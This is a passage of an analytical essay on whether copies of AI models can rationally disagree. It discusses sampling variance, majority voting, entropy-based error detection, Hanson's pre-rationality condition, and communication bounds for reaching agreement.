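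Total scores often vary less than this. *MemCode* (2026), which tests a memory system for AI agents, reports that scores from six repeated runs at temperature zero differed by at most 13 questions out of 1,540. More than 13 answers may have changed between runs, since gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

Rounding errors, like random draws, give a copy no private information. They can vary with the load on a server, which is unrelated to where Feynman was born.

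### Different contexts

Two copies that have read different documents have private information in Aumann's sense. Suppose one copy has a patient's blood test and another has the patient's medical history. Each context rules out different possibilities, so the copies may reasonably give different probabilities for a diagnosis. The same is true if one copy remembers earlier conversations that the other doesn't. An operator can give both copies all the documents instead of waiting for them to exchange probabilities until they converge. If the documents are also arranged identically, the copies have the same context and their answers can differ only by chance.

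A neutral paraphrase of a question changes what models write, even though it is not evidence about the answer. A leading question differs because it may reveal something about what the asker knows. According to *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24% of GPT-4o-mini's outputs were distinct when the same prompt was repeated at temperature zero, and 57% were distinct when the prompts varied slightly. These percentages measure differences in text, many of which may be harmless.

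Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found larger effects on the answers themselves. He shuffled the four options on 48 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The content of GPT-4.1-mini's most frequent answer stayed the same across the different orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. The order of the options isn't evidence, so when two copies' usual answers differ because of it, at least one of those answers can't reflect the correct posterior.

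Operators also assign roles to copies, and how the theorem applies depends on the role. A copy told to argue for the defense isn't reporting its own probability, so the theorem doesn't apply to what it writes. A copy told to answer as a cautious physician might recommend more tests because it gives more weight to the harm of missing a disease. Two agents can differ in values this way and still agree on every probability. But if the role also raises the copy's stated probability of the disease, it works like a different prior even though the weights are the same, because the instruction contains no evidence about the patient.

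### What a vote among copies can find

Suppose that copies with the same context answer X 70% of the time and Y otherwise, and that their draws are independent. Two copies then differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If five copies vote, the chance that X wins is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k} \approx 0.84$$

Suppose each copy of a model independently answers X 70% of the time and Y 30% of the time, and five copies vote. X wins 84% of the time, so voting does better than a single copy if X is right. If Y is right, the vote finds it only 16% of the time, about half as often as a single copy would. With 15 copies, X wins 95% of the time. Adding copies makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is right.

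Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of vote, which they called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The model reasons through a problem many times, and the most frequent final answer wins. They expected this to help because there are often several correct ways to reach the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. An answer with a 30% share can win easily if no other answer has more than 10%. With 40 samples per problem, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

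Voting works less well if many samples make the same mistake. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) compared one sample with a vote over 64 for two small models on GPQA Diamond. The vote lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on a minority of questions outweighed the losses on the rest. The losses can be small because a model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time can lose at most 10 percentage points on it.

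The 70/30 arithmetic assumes that each question has fixed answer shares and that copies draw from them independently. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, using questions where the majority was wrong. They estimated the shares from some runs, simulated independent draws, and compared the simulated agreement with that in a run they had held back. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. The GPT-4.1 data came from Ding's study, in which 53 people wrote their own prompts, so the shares may have varied from run to run. When copies given the same prompt agree on a wrong answer, the model's preference for that answer is usually enough to explain the agreement.

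Sampling a model repeatedly can still be useful, even though the copies have no private information, because a language model may find a proof in one run and miss it in the next. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three open-weight reasoning models answer 150 competition mathematics questions 16 times each. The majority was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was right in 87.7%. In 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong, then, some copy had found the right answer and been outvoted. In the other 57%, no sample was right, so even a perfect judge could not have picked the right answer.

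Ma and Zhang then generated eight more responses per question and overruled the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. More reasoning of the same kind rarely changed the result. It worked better to have the same model write programs to solve the problem and then run them. Requiring six of the eight programs to agree corrected about 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones. They didn't establish that running the code caused the improvement, but the result suggests that adding a copy that uses a different method helps more than adding another that uses the same one.

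### Spread as a sign of error

If a model's answers vary widely, it may not know the answer. To measure this, researchers have to ignore differences in phrasing, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a method that groups sampled answers by meaning and then calculates the entropy of the groups:

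$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Here p_c is the share of samples in group c. H is 0 if all the samples mean the same thing, 0.61 for a 70/30 split, and 0.69 for an even split between two answers. The 70/30 value is the same whichever answer is right, so entropy measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning and is only indirectly a sign of error. Farquhar and colleagues therefore aimed the method at confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that another sample might well be different.

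Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that this leaves out. They called an error self-consistent if the model's temperature-zero answer was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning. They scored each detection method by the chance that it would rate a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores nearly follow from the definition, because samples that all have the same meaning have zero entropy and so get the lowest possible suspicion rating.

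In the same study, larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary from one answer to the next, but they repeated the same wrong answer about as often as smaller models, or slightly more. Checking only whether a model's answers vary therefore misses a larger share of a larger model's errors.

In Ding's main study, which used 265,000 samples from the GPT-4.1 family, agreement among samples only weakly predicted whether the majority answer was right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in about three quarters of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. In a smaller test of newer models, with 48 questions and ten samples each, the corresponding error rates were 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make the models look worse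 than they are. Ding also found that a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples without making more errors.

Most of these tests used models that, unlike the strongest current ones, don't reason at length before they answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) isolated the effect of reasoning with two Qwen3 models that can run with it on or off. The weights are the same in both modes, so training can't explain any difference. On five benchmarks, reasoning always made two wrong answers to a question more likely to match. For the larger model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49.

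Reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. In Althoubi's data, these two effects roughly cancel for voting. When copies of a reasoning model agree, they are more likely to be right, but when the model is wrong, an overseer is less likely to be alerted by disagreement among its copies.

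### Whether one copy can be better than another

Two copies of one model have the same knowledge, because it is in the weights. Suppose one copy gets a hard chemistry question right and the other gets it wrong. If they answer each question separately, with the same prompt and fresh random draws, they still have the same chance of getting the next one right. With two students, we would have reason to trust the one who answered correctly more on the next chemistry question.

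Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, checked whether real systems behave this way. He had models answer whole sets of questions 30 to 100 times, and looked for groups of questions that a model tended to get right on the same passes and wrong on the others. His measure was the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of correlations between questions, which grows when many questions rise and fall together. With n questions and K passes, chance alone produces values up to about

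$$\lambda_+ = \left(1+\sqrt{n/K}\right)^2$$

For Llama-3-8B, with 100 passes and 173 questions that it sometimes got right, this limit is 5.36, and the observed value was 4.97. The value stayed below the limit in all 12 runs with independent draws.

The result changed when the questions in a pass shared a random seed, the number that determines the random draws. For Qwen2.5-7B, the eigenvalue was 10.0, above the limit of 2.7. The software picks a token by dividing each token's probability by a random number and taking the largest result. With a shared seed, every question gets the same random numbers, so a draw that favors the letter B does so on every question. The model is then more accurate on questions where B is correct and less accurate on the others.

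Sharing a few-shot prompt, which places a few worked examples before each question, also produced patterns in the answers. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters from the examples. Qwen2.5-7B did not, but its passes still resembled each other more when they shared an example.

As Ali acknowledges, this finding is mostly a check on the software, because fixed weights and independent draws leave nothing that could link two questions. The test covered only models with at most 8 billion parameters, and in simulations it usually missed a link confined to nine questions. But the finding does show that when one instance seems consistently better or worse than its copies, its context is the place to look for the cause. When an instance answers ten questions in one conversation, its earlier answers stay in its context and may affect all the later ones, much as a shared few-shot prompt does.

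### Disagreement that recurs in the same direction

Two copies with the same context and settings have the same chance of answering X. If each answers X 70% of the time and Y the rest, the first copy says X and the second says Y in 21% of runs, and the reverse happens in another 21%. Whatever the percentages, when the copies disagree, each is equally likely to be the one that said X. If we repeated the question until they had disagreed ten times, the chance that the same copy said X in all ten disagreements would be 1 in 512.

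If the contexts differ, the first copy might output X 70% of the time and the second only 40%. They would then disagree in 54% of runs, and the first copy would output X in 78% of those disagreements. Running the question again changes the individual answers but not this pattern. The direction of the disagreements is therefore more informative than their number, since two copies with the same context can disagree in up to half of all runs by chance.

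The new runs need fresh random draws. If the operator fixes a different seed for each copy, a chance difference between the copies will repeat in every run. The same can happen at temperature zero if each copy always runs on its own hardware with the same batch size, because the same rounding errors will again decide between tokens with nearly equal scores.

If two copies keep disagreeing in the same direction when their answers are resampled, the cause is a difference in their contexts or settings rather than chance. The difference may be a document that only one copy has, in which case that copy may know better. But a different order of answer options can produce an equally stable disagreement, so the persistence doesn't show that either copy has evidence the other lacks.

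## Can different training justify different priors?

Two separately trained models can read the same context and disagree in the same direction every time, because training gave them different weights. If the weights work as a prior, the models have different priors, and Aumann's theorem doesn't rule out their disagreeing forever. This would justify almost any disagreement between models, unless an agent that learns where its prior came from sometimes has to give it up, as Hanson (2006) argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*.

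Hanson imagines two astronomers who know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. They attribute the disagreement to different priors. But learning what caused a belief can be a reason to drop it. If you learned that you were convinced that fleas sing because an experimenter had physically altered your brain, it would seem irrational to stay convinced. *Rationality Requires Common Priors* (Hanson 2018) uses the example of a probe that randomly changed your prior a few minutes ago. You would probably want to reverse the change. Genes and upbringing also shape people's priors, and it isn't obvious that they deserve more trust than the probe.

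### Hanson's condition

The usual models of belief can't express this worry. In them, an agent's prior is the same in every state, so no agent can assign a probability to having received a different one. Hanson builds a larger model in which each state combines an ordinary state of the world with a list p₁, …, p_N of the priors that the N agents receive. He also gives each agent a pre-agent, an imaginary earlier self that doesn't yet know who will get which prior. The probabilities that agent i's pre-agent assigns to these larger states are its pre-prior, q_i. Different agents may have different pre-priors.

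Hanson's condition, which he calls pre-rationality, links the two. For every event E,

$$q_i(E \mid p_1, \dots, p_N) = p_i(E)$$

If the pre-agent learned only which priors everyone had received, it would have to give E the same probability as agent i's prior does. In other words, the agent must be able to treat receiving its prior as evidence, and the prior itself as the correct response to that evidence.

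Two theorems follow almost immediately, because the right-hand side contains only agent i's own prior:

- Once pre-agent i knows p_i, the other agents' priors tell it nothing more about E. Changing p_j on the left can't change the right.
- Agent i's own prior does tell it something about E, because q_i(E | p_i) = p_i(E). In the pre-agent's view, the agent would have received a prior more favorable to E only in situations where E was more likely.

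A corollary concerns swapped priors. Suppose agent i has prior P and agent j has prior P′, and pre-agent i thinks that E would be just as likely if they had received each other's:

$$q_i(E \mid p_i = P,\ p_j = P') = q_i(E \mid p_i = P',\ p_j = P)$$

By the condition, the left side is P(E) and the right side is P′(E), so the two priors must agree about E.

Suppose Alice, one of the astronomers, gives an infinite universe a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.3. Alice's pre-prior must give it 0.8 conditional on the priors they actually received, and 0.3 conditional on those priors being swapped. Bob's must give it 0.3 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Each must believe that their own prior tracked the truth, and that the other's did so only insofar as it varied with their own. They therefore disagree about how priors arise as well as about the universe. If Alice instead thinks the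 swap was equally likely, whatever the size of the universe, she can't rationally keep a prior that differs from Bob's.

Hanson thinks that ordinary science rules out most claims that a person's prior has a special origin. If there were a gene for optimism, you and your sister would inherit it by the same random rules, and you would be no more likely to get it in a world where optimism was justified. A prior that reflects the species average might pass this test, but it wouldn't justify differences within the species. The same goes for culture, unless some children are better at picking out the accurate parts of what adults tell them. Hanson counts that as a difference in information, not in priors.

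One objection is that a pre-agent with no experience can't know any genetics. Hanson answers this by adding background knowledge B to both sides of the condition, which becomes q_i(E | p₁, …, p_N, B) = p_i(E | B). The swap argument also works only if the pre-agent gives the swap some chance of happening, and Hanson doesn't rule out denying this. Someone who insists that they were always bound to get their prior can satisfy the condition trivially, though this is hard to reconcile with having inherited it by chance.

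### A prior chosen by a coin toss

Wei Dai, who wrote two posts about Hanson's paper, tested the condition on an artificial case. An AI has a prior about a future coin toss, A. Its programmer tosses another coin, B, to choose that prior. If B lands heads, the AI gets an optimistic prior, which gives heads on A a probability of 0.6. If B lands tails, it gets a pessimistic one, which gives heads on A a probability of 0.4. The programmer tells the AI that the two tosses are independent.

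Pre-rationality requires

$$q(A = \text{heads} \mid B = \text{heads}) = 0.6, \qquad q(A = \text{heads} \mid B = \text{tails}) = 0.4$$

But if the AI believes the programmer, the result of B can't affect the probability of heads on A, so both expressions must equal the same number. No number is both 0.6 and 0.4, so no pre-prior that treats the tosses as independent satisfies the condition. One that treats them as correlated can:

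| | A lands heads | A lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| B lands heads (optimistic prior) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B lands tails (pessimistic prior) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Here the coins match 60% of the time. To be pre-rational, the AI would have to believe that the toss which chose its prior somehow predicts the toss the prior is about.

Adding a second AI turns this into an origin dispute. Suppose the programmer gives it whichever prior the first AI didn't get. The first AI still has to believe that the coins tend to match. The second gets the optimistic prior when B lands tails, so it has to believe that they tend to differ. These beliefs contradict each other, and the programmer knows that both are wrong.

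It is less clear what the AI should do about this. In the discussion that followed, Hanson suggested that an agent with a reasonable pre-prior should change its prior to fit it. Wei Dai replied that this wouldn't help. An optimistic AI that thinks about how it was made will still give heads on A a probability of 0.6, because it has no other opinion about A. It will conclude that its prior is fine but would have been wrong if B had landed tails. A pessimistic AI would conclude the reverse. The condition shows that something is wrong with both AIs, but not what probability they should adopt.

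### How far the condition reaches

Another commenter described a lottery whose prize is a kit for building an AI. Riana, who is rational, wins it and builds an AI that gives every ticket in the next lottery a 1 in 1,000 chance. If Sally, who is superstitious, had won instead, her AI would have given her next ticket a 1 in 10 chance. It seems reasonable for Riana's AI to regard the AI that Sally would have built as mistaken. But pre-rationality forbids this, because it requires Sally's ticket to have a 1 in 10 chance in the situation where her AI believes it does.

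Hanson accepted that, by his definition, an agent is not pre-rational if it reasonably believes that a crazy programmer would have given it crazy beliefs. He said his main aim was only to show that people who aren't crazy, and who commonly believe this of each other, can't excuse a disagreement by pointing to different priors.

This answer weakens the objection, but I think it also shows that the condition is too strong as a general test of rationality, since Riana's AI has made no mistake. The argument about symmetry still holds, because the AIs with the coin-toss priors can't point to any relevant difference like the one between Sally and the maker of Riana's AI.

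In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, abramdemski (2018) also worries about the lack of guidance. The post reads Hanson as claiming that once you learn about an arbitrary influence on your prior, such as a gene for optimism, you should correct for it, and that you are pre-rational afterwards. On this reading, he doesn't claim that whatever produced your prior was rational. But Hanson doesn't say what a prior must be like for learning about its origin to produce the right correction. Real agents also don't have pre-priors, so it is unclear why they should follow a rule about them.

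In one of the post's examples, cosmic rays occasionally alter a robot's stored probabilities. Its designers can write the rest of its beliefs so that it repairs itself when it sees evidence of a hit, if the damage isn't too great. This works because the robot still has an undamaged standard to return to, which Wei Dai's AI never had.

In reply to the post, Hanson said that nobody should expect a complete method for becoming rational, and that he was adding one constraint to a list. abramdemski partly agreed, and compared the paper to John Nash's original work on equilibrium in games, where Nash didn't have to explain how players would reach an equilibrium. But if no sensible agent could become pre-rational, that would count against the condition.

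There is a simpler reason to distrust arbitrary differences, which needs no pre-agents. In the comments on the post, someone imagined people who set their prior for each claim by rolling a die and dividing by ten, and asked why anyone should prefer the average, 0.35, to their own number. The answer is that averaging removes random variation. Let t be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let m be the average prior. The expected squared error of a randomly chosen person's prior p is

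$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p-t)^2\right] = (m-t)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Replacing p with m removes the second term, which is about 0.029 for the die. This improvement is the same whether the claim is true or false, but it doesn't make 0.35 a good estimate. As abramdemski notes, averaging is still worse than a proper Bayesian update. Someone who knows their prior came from a better source than the others has no reason to average.

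### Whether rationality requires a common prior

Economists had argued about common priors long before Hanson's paper. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities, when Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. Morris's best-known argument, which Lederman quotes, is that people with common priors couldn't publicly disagree about anything, yet apparently rational people do so all the time. Lederman's own models weaken this argument, because in them people with common priors do openly disagree. Unlike Morris, Aumann held that differences in people's probabilities should reflect only differences in their information.

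People's choices can't settle the matter. As Hanson points out, a choice depends on probabilities multiplied by utilities. We can therefore redescribe people with different priors as having a common prior and different utilities, or the other way round, without changing anything they do. He thinks that we still mean different things when we call an outcome unlikely and when we call it unimportant. I agree, and this seems to me the best answer to Morris's question. A taste for sweet food that you owe to a random gene isn't a mistake about anything, so you have no reason to average it with your sister's. A probability can be too high or too low. (According to abramdemski, Wei Dai thinks that if the origin argument works for probabilities, it works for utilities too, and Hanson disagrees.)

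The economist Faruk Gul raises a more radical objection in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998). He argues that the common prior assumption fails on either of two readings. If the model only describes what people now believe about the world and each other, there was no earlier stage at which they could have shared a prior. If there was such a stage, then treating it as Aumann does is "distinctively non-Bayesian", and the common prior still needs a defense.

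Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, reply that we can define a common prior by what people believe now. They use an example of Gul's. One person knows whether it is raining. The other doesn't, and gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. The first person doesn't know which, and considers both equally likely whatever the weather. All this is common knowledge. Now consider a payment that depends on the state:

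| Is it raining? | Second person's probability of rain | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | 0 |
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| No | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| No | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The first person expects 0.11 whether or not it is raining, since 0.11 is the average of 0 and 0.22 and also of 0.20 and 0.02. The second person expects 0.12 in every state, which is 0.6 × 0.20 in one case and the average of 0.22 and 0.02 in the other. So it is common knowledge that they value the same payment differently. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply here, because the two have no commonly known probabilities for any uncertain event. But the difference shows that their beliefs can't have come from a common prior, because in finite models a common prior exists exactly when there is no bet from which it is common knowledge that everyone expects to gain.

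This answers the charge that the assumption is meaningless, but it doesn't explain why rational people should satisfy it. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, considers Aumann's defense purely formal and proposes replacing it with an account based on people reasoning symmetrically.

Agents with different histories may still have a common prior in the relevant sense if only present beliefs matter. Hellman (2013), in *Almost Common Priors*, gives an example with eight states. One agent starts by giving states 1 to 6 a probability of 1/9 each and states 7 and 8 a probability of 1/6 each. The other gives 1/16 to each of states 1 to 4 and 3/16 to each of the rest. The first then learns which of {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8} contains the true state, and the second learns which of {1,2,3,4} and {5,6,7,8} does. Each agent now considers all the states in that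 set equally likely. Each would have the same current beliefs if it had started by giving every state a probability of 1/8, so the two can't agree to disagree. Likewise, different training doesn't prove that two models' current beliefs conflict.

### How training makes models differ

The pre-agent is hypothetical when the agents are people. But a developer about to train a language model is in roughly the pre-agent's position, knowing the training recipe but not what the resulting model will believe. The developer can also run the recipe again, whereas a person's upbringing can't be repeated. Experiments can therefore help determine whether a model's prior has a special origin, though they can only partly settle the question.

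Some differences come from chance. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, both set by a random seed. Suppose a developer trains two models on the same data with different seeds. Averaged over many runs, one gives a drug a 0.7 probability of causing headaches and the other gives it 0.5. The seeds have nothing to do with the drug, so the developer could just as easily have swapped them, whatever the drug does. By Hanson's corollary, neither model can justify keeping its own number. Moving both to 0.6 would reduce their average squared error by 0.01, for the same reason as with the die.

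Extra training data, by contrast, can give one model evidence that the other lacks, such as a later trial of the drug. Treating the weights as a prior obscures this, because the weights already contain the evidence. In Hanson's terms that evidence still counts as information, and the model without it should take the other's answer seriously. The models may be unable to list the documents behind their opinions, so they may have to learn from each other's probabilities, as Aumann's agents do.

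After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further to give the kinds of answers they prefer. This is post-training, and whether it tracks the truth depends on what they reward. If they reward correct solutions to mathematics problems, it should. But suppose a company rewards warnings about side effects because a missed warning could be expensive. The model's stated probability of headaches then rises whether or not the drug causes them. If the model's estimate rose along with its statements, keeping the higher estimate would be like keeping the opinion that came from the brain probe. (If only the statements changed, the problem is one of honesty.)

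To use Hanson's argument against its own prior, a model would need to know that the other model's answer didn't come from better evidence, and how their training differed. It would also need some idea of whether that difference is connected with the truth about the question. A model has no memory of its own training. It may have read about it, or an operator may describe it in the prompt, but post-training also shapes what a model says about itself.

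Test results are better evidence. If one model answers 90% of a set of fresh pharmacology questions correctly and another answers 70%, that is good reason to think the first model's training made it more accurate on that subject. The first model can then keep its opinion without claiming any unexplained privilege, much as Riana's AI can. Without such results, a difference in training explains why two models disagree but doesn't justify either one's opinion.

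### Lasting differences between real models

Lederman finds it plausible that scientists with similar educations finish their training with the same priors about their own field. We might expect something similar of models trained on much the same text. The evidence is mixed, and none of it isolates the effect of a seed, because the models compared come from different companies or generations and differ in many ways.

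In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven inexpensive models, each from a different developer, read 1,946 transcripts of company managers answering analysts' questions. The models ran at temperature zero with identical instructions and scored each transcript on 13 measures, such as how positive it was or how much political risk it described. The average rank correlation between two models' scores was 0.52. It was 0.85 for positivity but only 0.32 for integrity, one of the measures of company culture.

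On average, 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on. Another 33% came from some models scoring consistently higher than others. The remaining 32% came from particular models reacting differently to particular transcripts, though this part may include some noise, even at temperature zero.

Extra information doesn't seem to explain much of this. Models whose training data ended at similar times agreed no more than models whose data ended many months apart. The models also didn't disagree more about transcripts that were followed by more disagreement among analysts or investors. Boustanifar and Mansouri conclude that much of the divergence is specific to the models. They also found that newer, stronger models disagreed less, though a substantial gap remained.

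But a stable difference in scores needn't be a difference in priors about the world. For a transcript in which managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs, OpenAI's model gave a political risk score of 0.75 and cited the tariffs. Alibaba's Qwen model also mentioned the discussion but gave a score of 0, so the models differed on whether it counted as political risk. On another measure, the models had to count specific details, such as names and dates, and divide by the number of words. Their word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true figure to more than twice it. Using the true word count raised the average correlation from 0.23 to 0.47, which means that much of the disagreement came from miscounting words.

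Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found a closer link between disagreement among models and disagreement among people. They took 14 classification tasks from political science, such as deciding whether a text concerns gun control, with 100 texts in each. Thirteen models and three doctoral students labeled every text by the same written rules. To measure disagreement among the models, the researchers calculated

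$$G = 2p(1-p)$$

where p is the share of models that answer yes. G is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. In the seven tasks on which the students agreed most, G averaged 0.075 for texts that the students labeled unanimously and 0.250 for texts that divided them. In the other seven tasks, it rose from 0.085 to 0.239.

For one task, the researchers also wrote clearer rules, and the students' agreement with each other rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the students, though two of the older, smaller ones did worse with the longer instructions. Much of the original disagreement on this task was evidently about what the question meant.

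The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Analysts' forecasts and share trading depend on much more than how people read one transcript, so they are a weak test of whether the transcript was ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues used a better test, comparing the models with people doing the same task. Their yes/no labels can hide a model's habit of scoring everything slightly higher than other models do. Ambiguous questions and stable habits probably both contribute, so it makes sense to check that the models are answering the same question before blaming a disagreement on different priors.

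### How much disagreement small differences allow

Even if two models do have different priors, the priors may be close. Hellman shows that in this case the room for disagreement is small too. For each of two agents, take all the priors that would produce the agent's current beliefs, then find the pair, one from each agent, that is closest together. Hellman's prior distance, δ, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each state. This is also the largest gap between the two priors on any event. If η₁ and η₂ are the agents' commonly known probabilities for an event, then

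$$|\eta_1 - \eta_2| \le \delta$$

As in Aumann's proof, each agent's number is what its own prior implies given only what is common knowledge. Two such numbers can't differ by more than the priors do over the states consistent with what is common knowledge. When δ is 0, the agents have a common prior and the result is Aumann's theorem.

Bets have a similar limit. If δ is 0.01 and nobody can win or lose more than $100, it can't be common knowledge that both agents expect to gain more than $1. Conversely, if two models' commonly known probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, and the theorem's other assumptions hold, their priors must differ by at least 0.3 on some event, so a tiny difference left over from training can't explain the disagreement.

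This applies to the models' priors over the states that remain possible after all the public evidence, not to their priors before that evidence. Suppose one model gives a rare fault in a machine a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, a gap of less than one percentage point. Both then receive a test result that is 99 times as likely if the fault is present. The first model's probability rises to 50% and the second's to about 9%. Two models can therefore agree closely on routine questions and still disagree widely after surprising evidence, even if both update perfectly.

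## How much disagreement do limited reasoning and limited communication explain?

Two agents with the same prior can still finish a conversation with different opinions, because they stopped talking too soon or because the calculations were too hard for them. Scott Aaronson began the work that became *The Complexity of Agreement* suspecting that honest, rational people might disagree because reaching agreement takes too much communication. His results count against that explanation, but less strongly against the explanation that people's reasoning is limited.

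### How many messages agreement takes

Exact agreement can be expensive. If Alice and Bob each have n bits of private information, they may have to send each other all of it. Aaronson therefore asks only that their estimates come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, where the probability covers all the situations that their shared prior allows for. He proves that two agents who take turns announcing their estimates get this close after at most

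$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is 1,000 messages. If the agents only want to come within 0.25 of each other, with a 75% chance of success, 64 messages are enough. The formula doesn't contain n, so it makes no difference whether each agent has read a page or a library.

The proof uses the fact that the announced numbers form a martingale. Let a be the number that Alice announces and b Bob's estimate after he hears it. Over all the cases in which Alice announces a particular number, Bob's next estimate averages out to that same number, and it follows that

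$$\mathbb{E}[b^2] - \mathbb{E}[a^2] = \mathbb{E}\left[(b-a)^2\right]$$

As long as the two are more than ε apart with probability at least δ, the right-hand side is greater than δε², so each message raises the average squared estimate by more than δε². An estimate lies between 0 and 1, so its square can't average more than 1, and at most 1/(δε²) such increases are possible.

Aaronson gets a similar result when the agents can say only "high", "medium" or "low", so the result doesn't depend on hiding a lot of information in the digits of a single real number. Each agent uses these words to compare their own estimate with that of an imaginary onlooker who has the same prior and hears the conversation but has no private information. The number of messages still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²), though the proof multiplies it by 3,072, a constant Aaronson did not try to reduce.

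Some conversations take nearly 1/ε² messages. Aaronson constructs a question on which each agent holds a string of private bits, and each bit matters only in combination with one that the other agent holds. Every message that settles one disagreement creates a new one. For the same question, he also finds a procedure that needs only two messages, in which the agents send batches of bits with increasing amounts of random noise added. Agents may therefore be slow to agree because of how they communicate, rather than because of how much they know.

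These results show that two Bayesians with a common prior can't justify a large, lasting disagreement by saying that they would have to explain everything they know to resolve it. They can still say that they ran out of time, because the formula gives no useful guarantee for an exchange of only three or four messages.

The result also depends on the shared prior. If that prior is wrong about the world, both agents may consider the true situation nearly impossible, in which case the bound doesn't apply. Aaronson says he has really proved that both agents enter the conversation expecting to agree. Copies of a model with the same misleading prior could both expect to agree and then fail to.

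### What changes if the priors differ

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the common prior. He treats the alignment of AI systems with people as a problem of reaching approximate agreement on M questions among N agents, each with their own prior. For two agents and one question, he gives an upper bound of order

$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages, where D is the number of possible states. The new term can be enormous. If the answer depends on 30 yes/no facts, D is over a billion, whereas Aaronson's bound for agents with a common prior doesn't depend on D at all.

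In the first stage of Nayebi's procedure, the agents exchange estimates until their current beliefs could have come from a common prior, as the beliefs in Hellman's eight-state example could. In the second stage, they adopt that prior and continue as Aaronson's agents do. The first stage can take a number of messages proportional to D, because the agents may have to split their cells of possible states repeatedly before their beliefs are consistent with a common prior.

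This works only if the messages keep excluding states. They don't in the earlier example of two AIs whose programmer gave them opposite priors about a coin toss. Each knows the other's prior and neither has private information, so when one announces 0.6 and the other 0.4, neither learns anything. They could repeat this forever without arriving at a common prior, unless they decided to adopt one. Nayebi's proof relies on the claim that a disagreement always leads to a surprising message, but that claim is false here. His upper bound is therefore best read as applying to disagreements that the agents' evidence can eventually settle.

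He also proves lower bounds, which concern the number of bits that agents must exchange in the worst case. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, gives three of them. Here ν measures how far apart the priors are:

| Methods covered | Bits needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Any method | M N² log(1/ε) |
| Methods that keep the agents' final beliefs about as close as their priors were | M N² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
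| Methods that first build a common prior and in which each bit shifts the odds by a limited factor | M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

Nayebi draws his main lesson from M and N. Getting AI systems to agree with many people about a very long list of values takes a lot of communication, however capable everyone is, so he recommends a short list. But for two instances and one question, MN² is only 4, and log₂(1/ε) is about 7 for ε = 0.01. The general lower bound therefore explains almost no disagreement between two instances. Only the last bound contains D, and it covers only one family of methods. Two models with different priors may need a very long conversation, but these results leave open whether a quicker method exists.

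### The cost of imitating a Bayesian

A short conversation helps only if the agents can work out what the messages mean. An ideal Bayesian keeps a probability for every state of the world, and if it takes 10,000 bits to describe a state, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. Aaronson asks what agents could achieve with two more modest abilities: working out the answer to the question in any given state, and picking a random state from those their original evidence allows.

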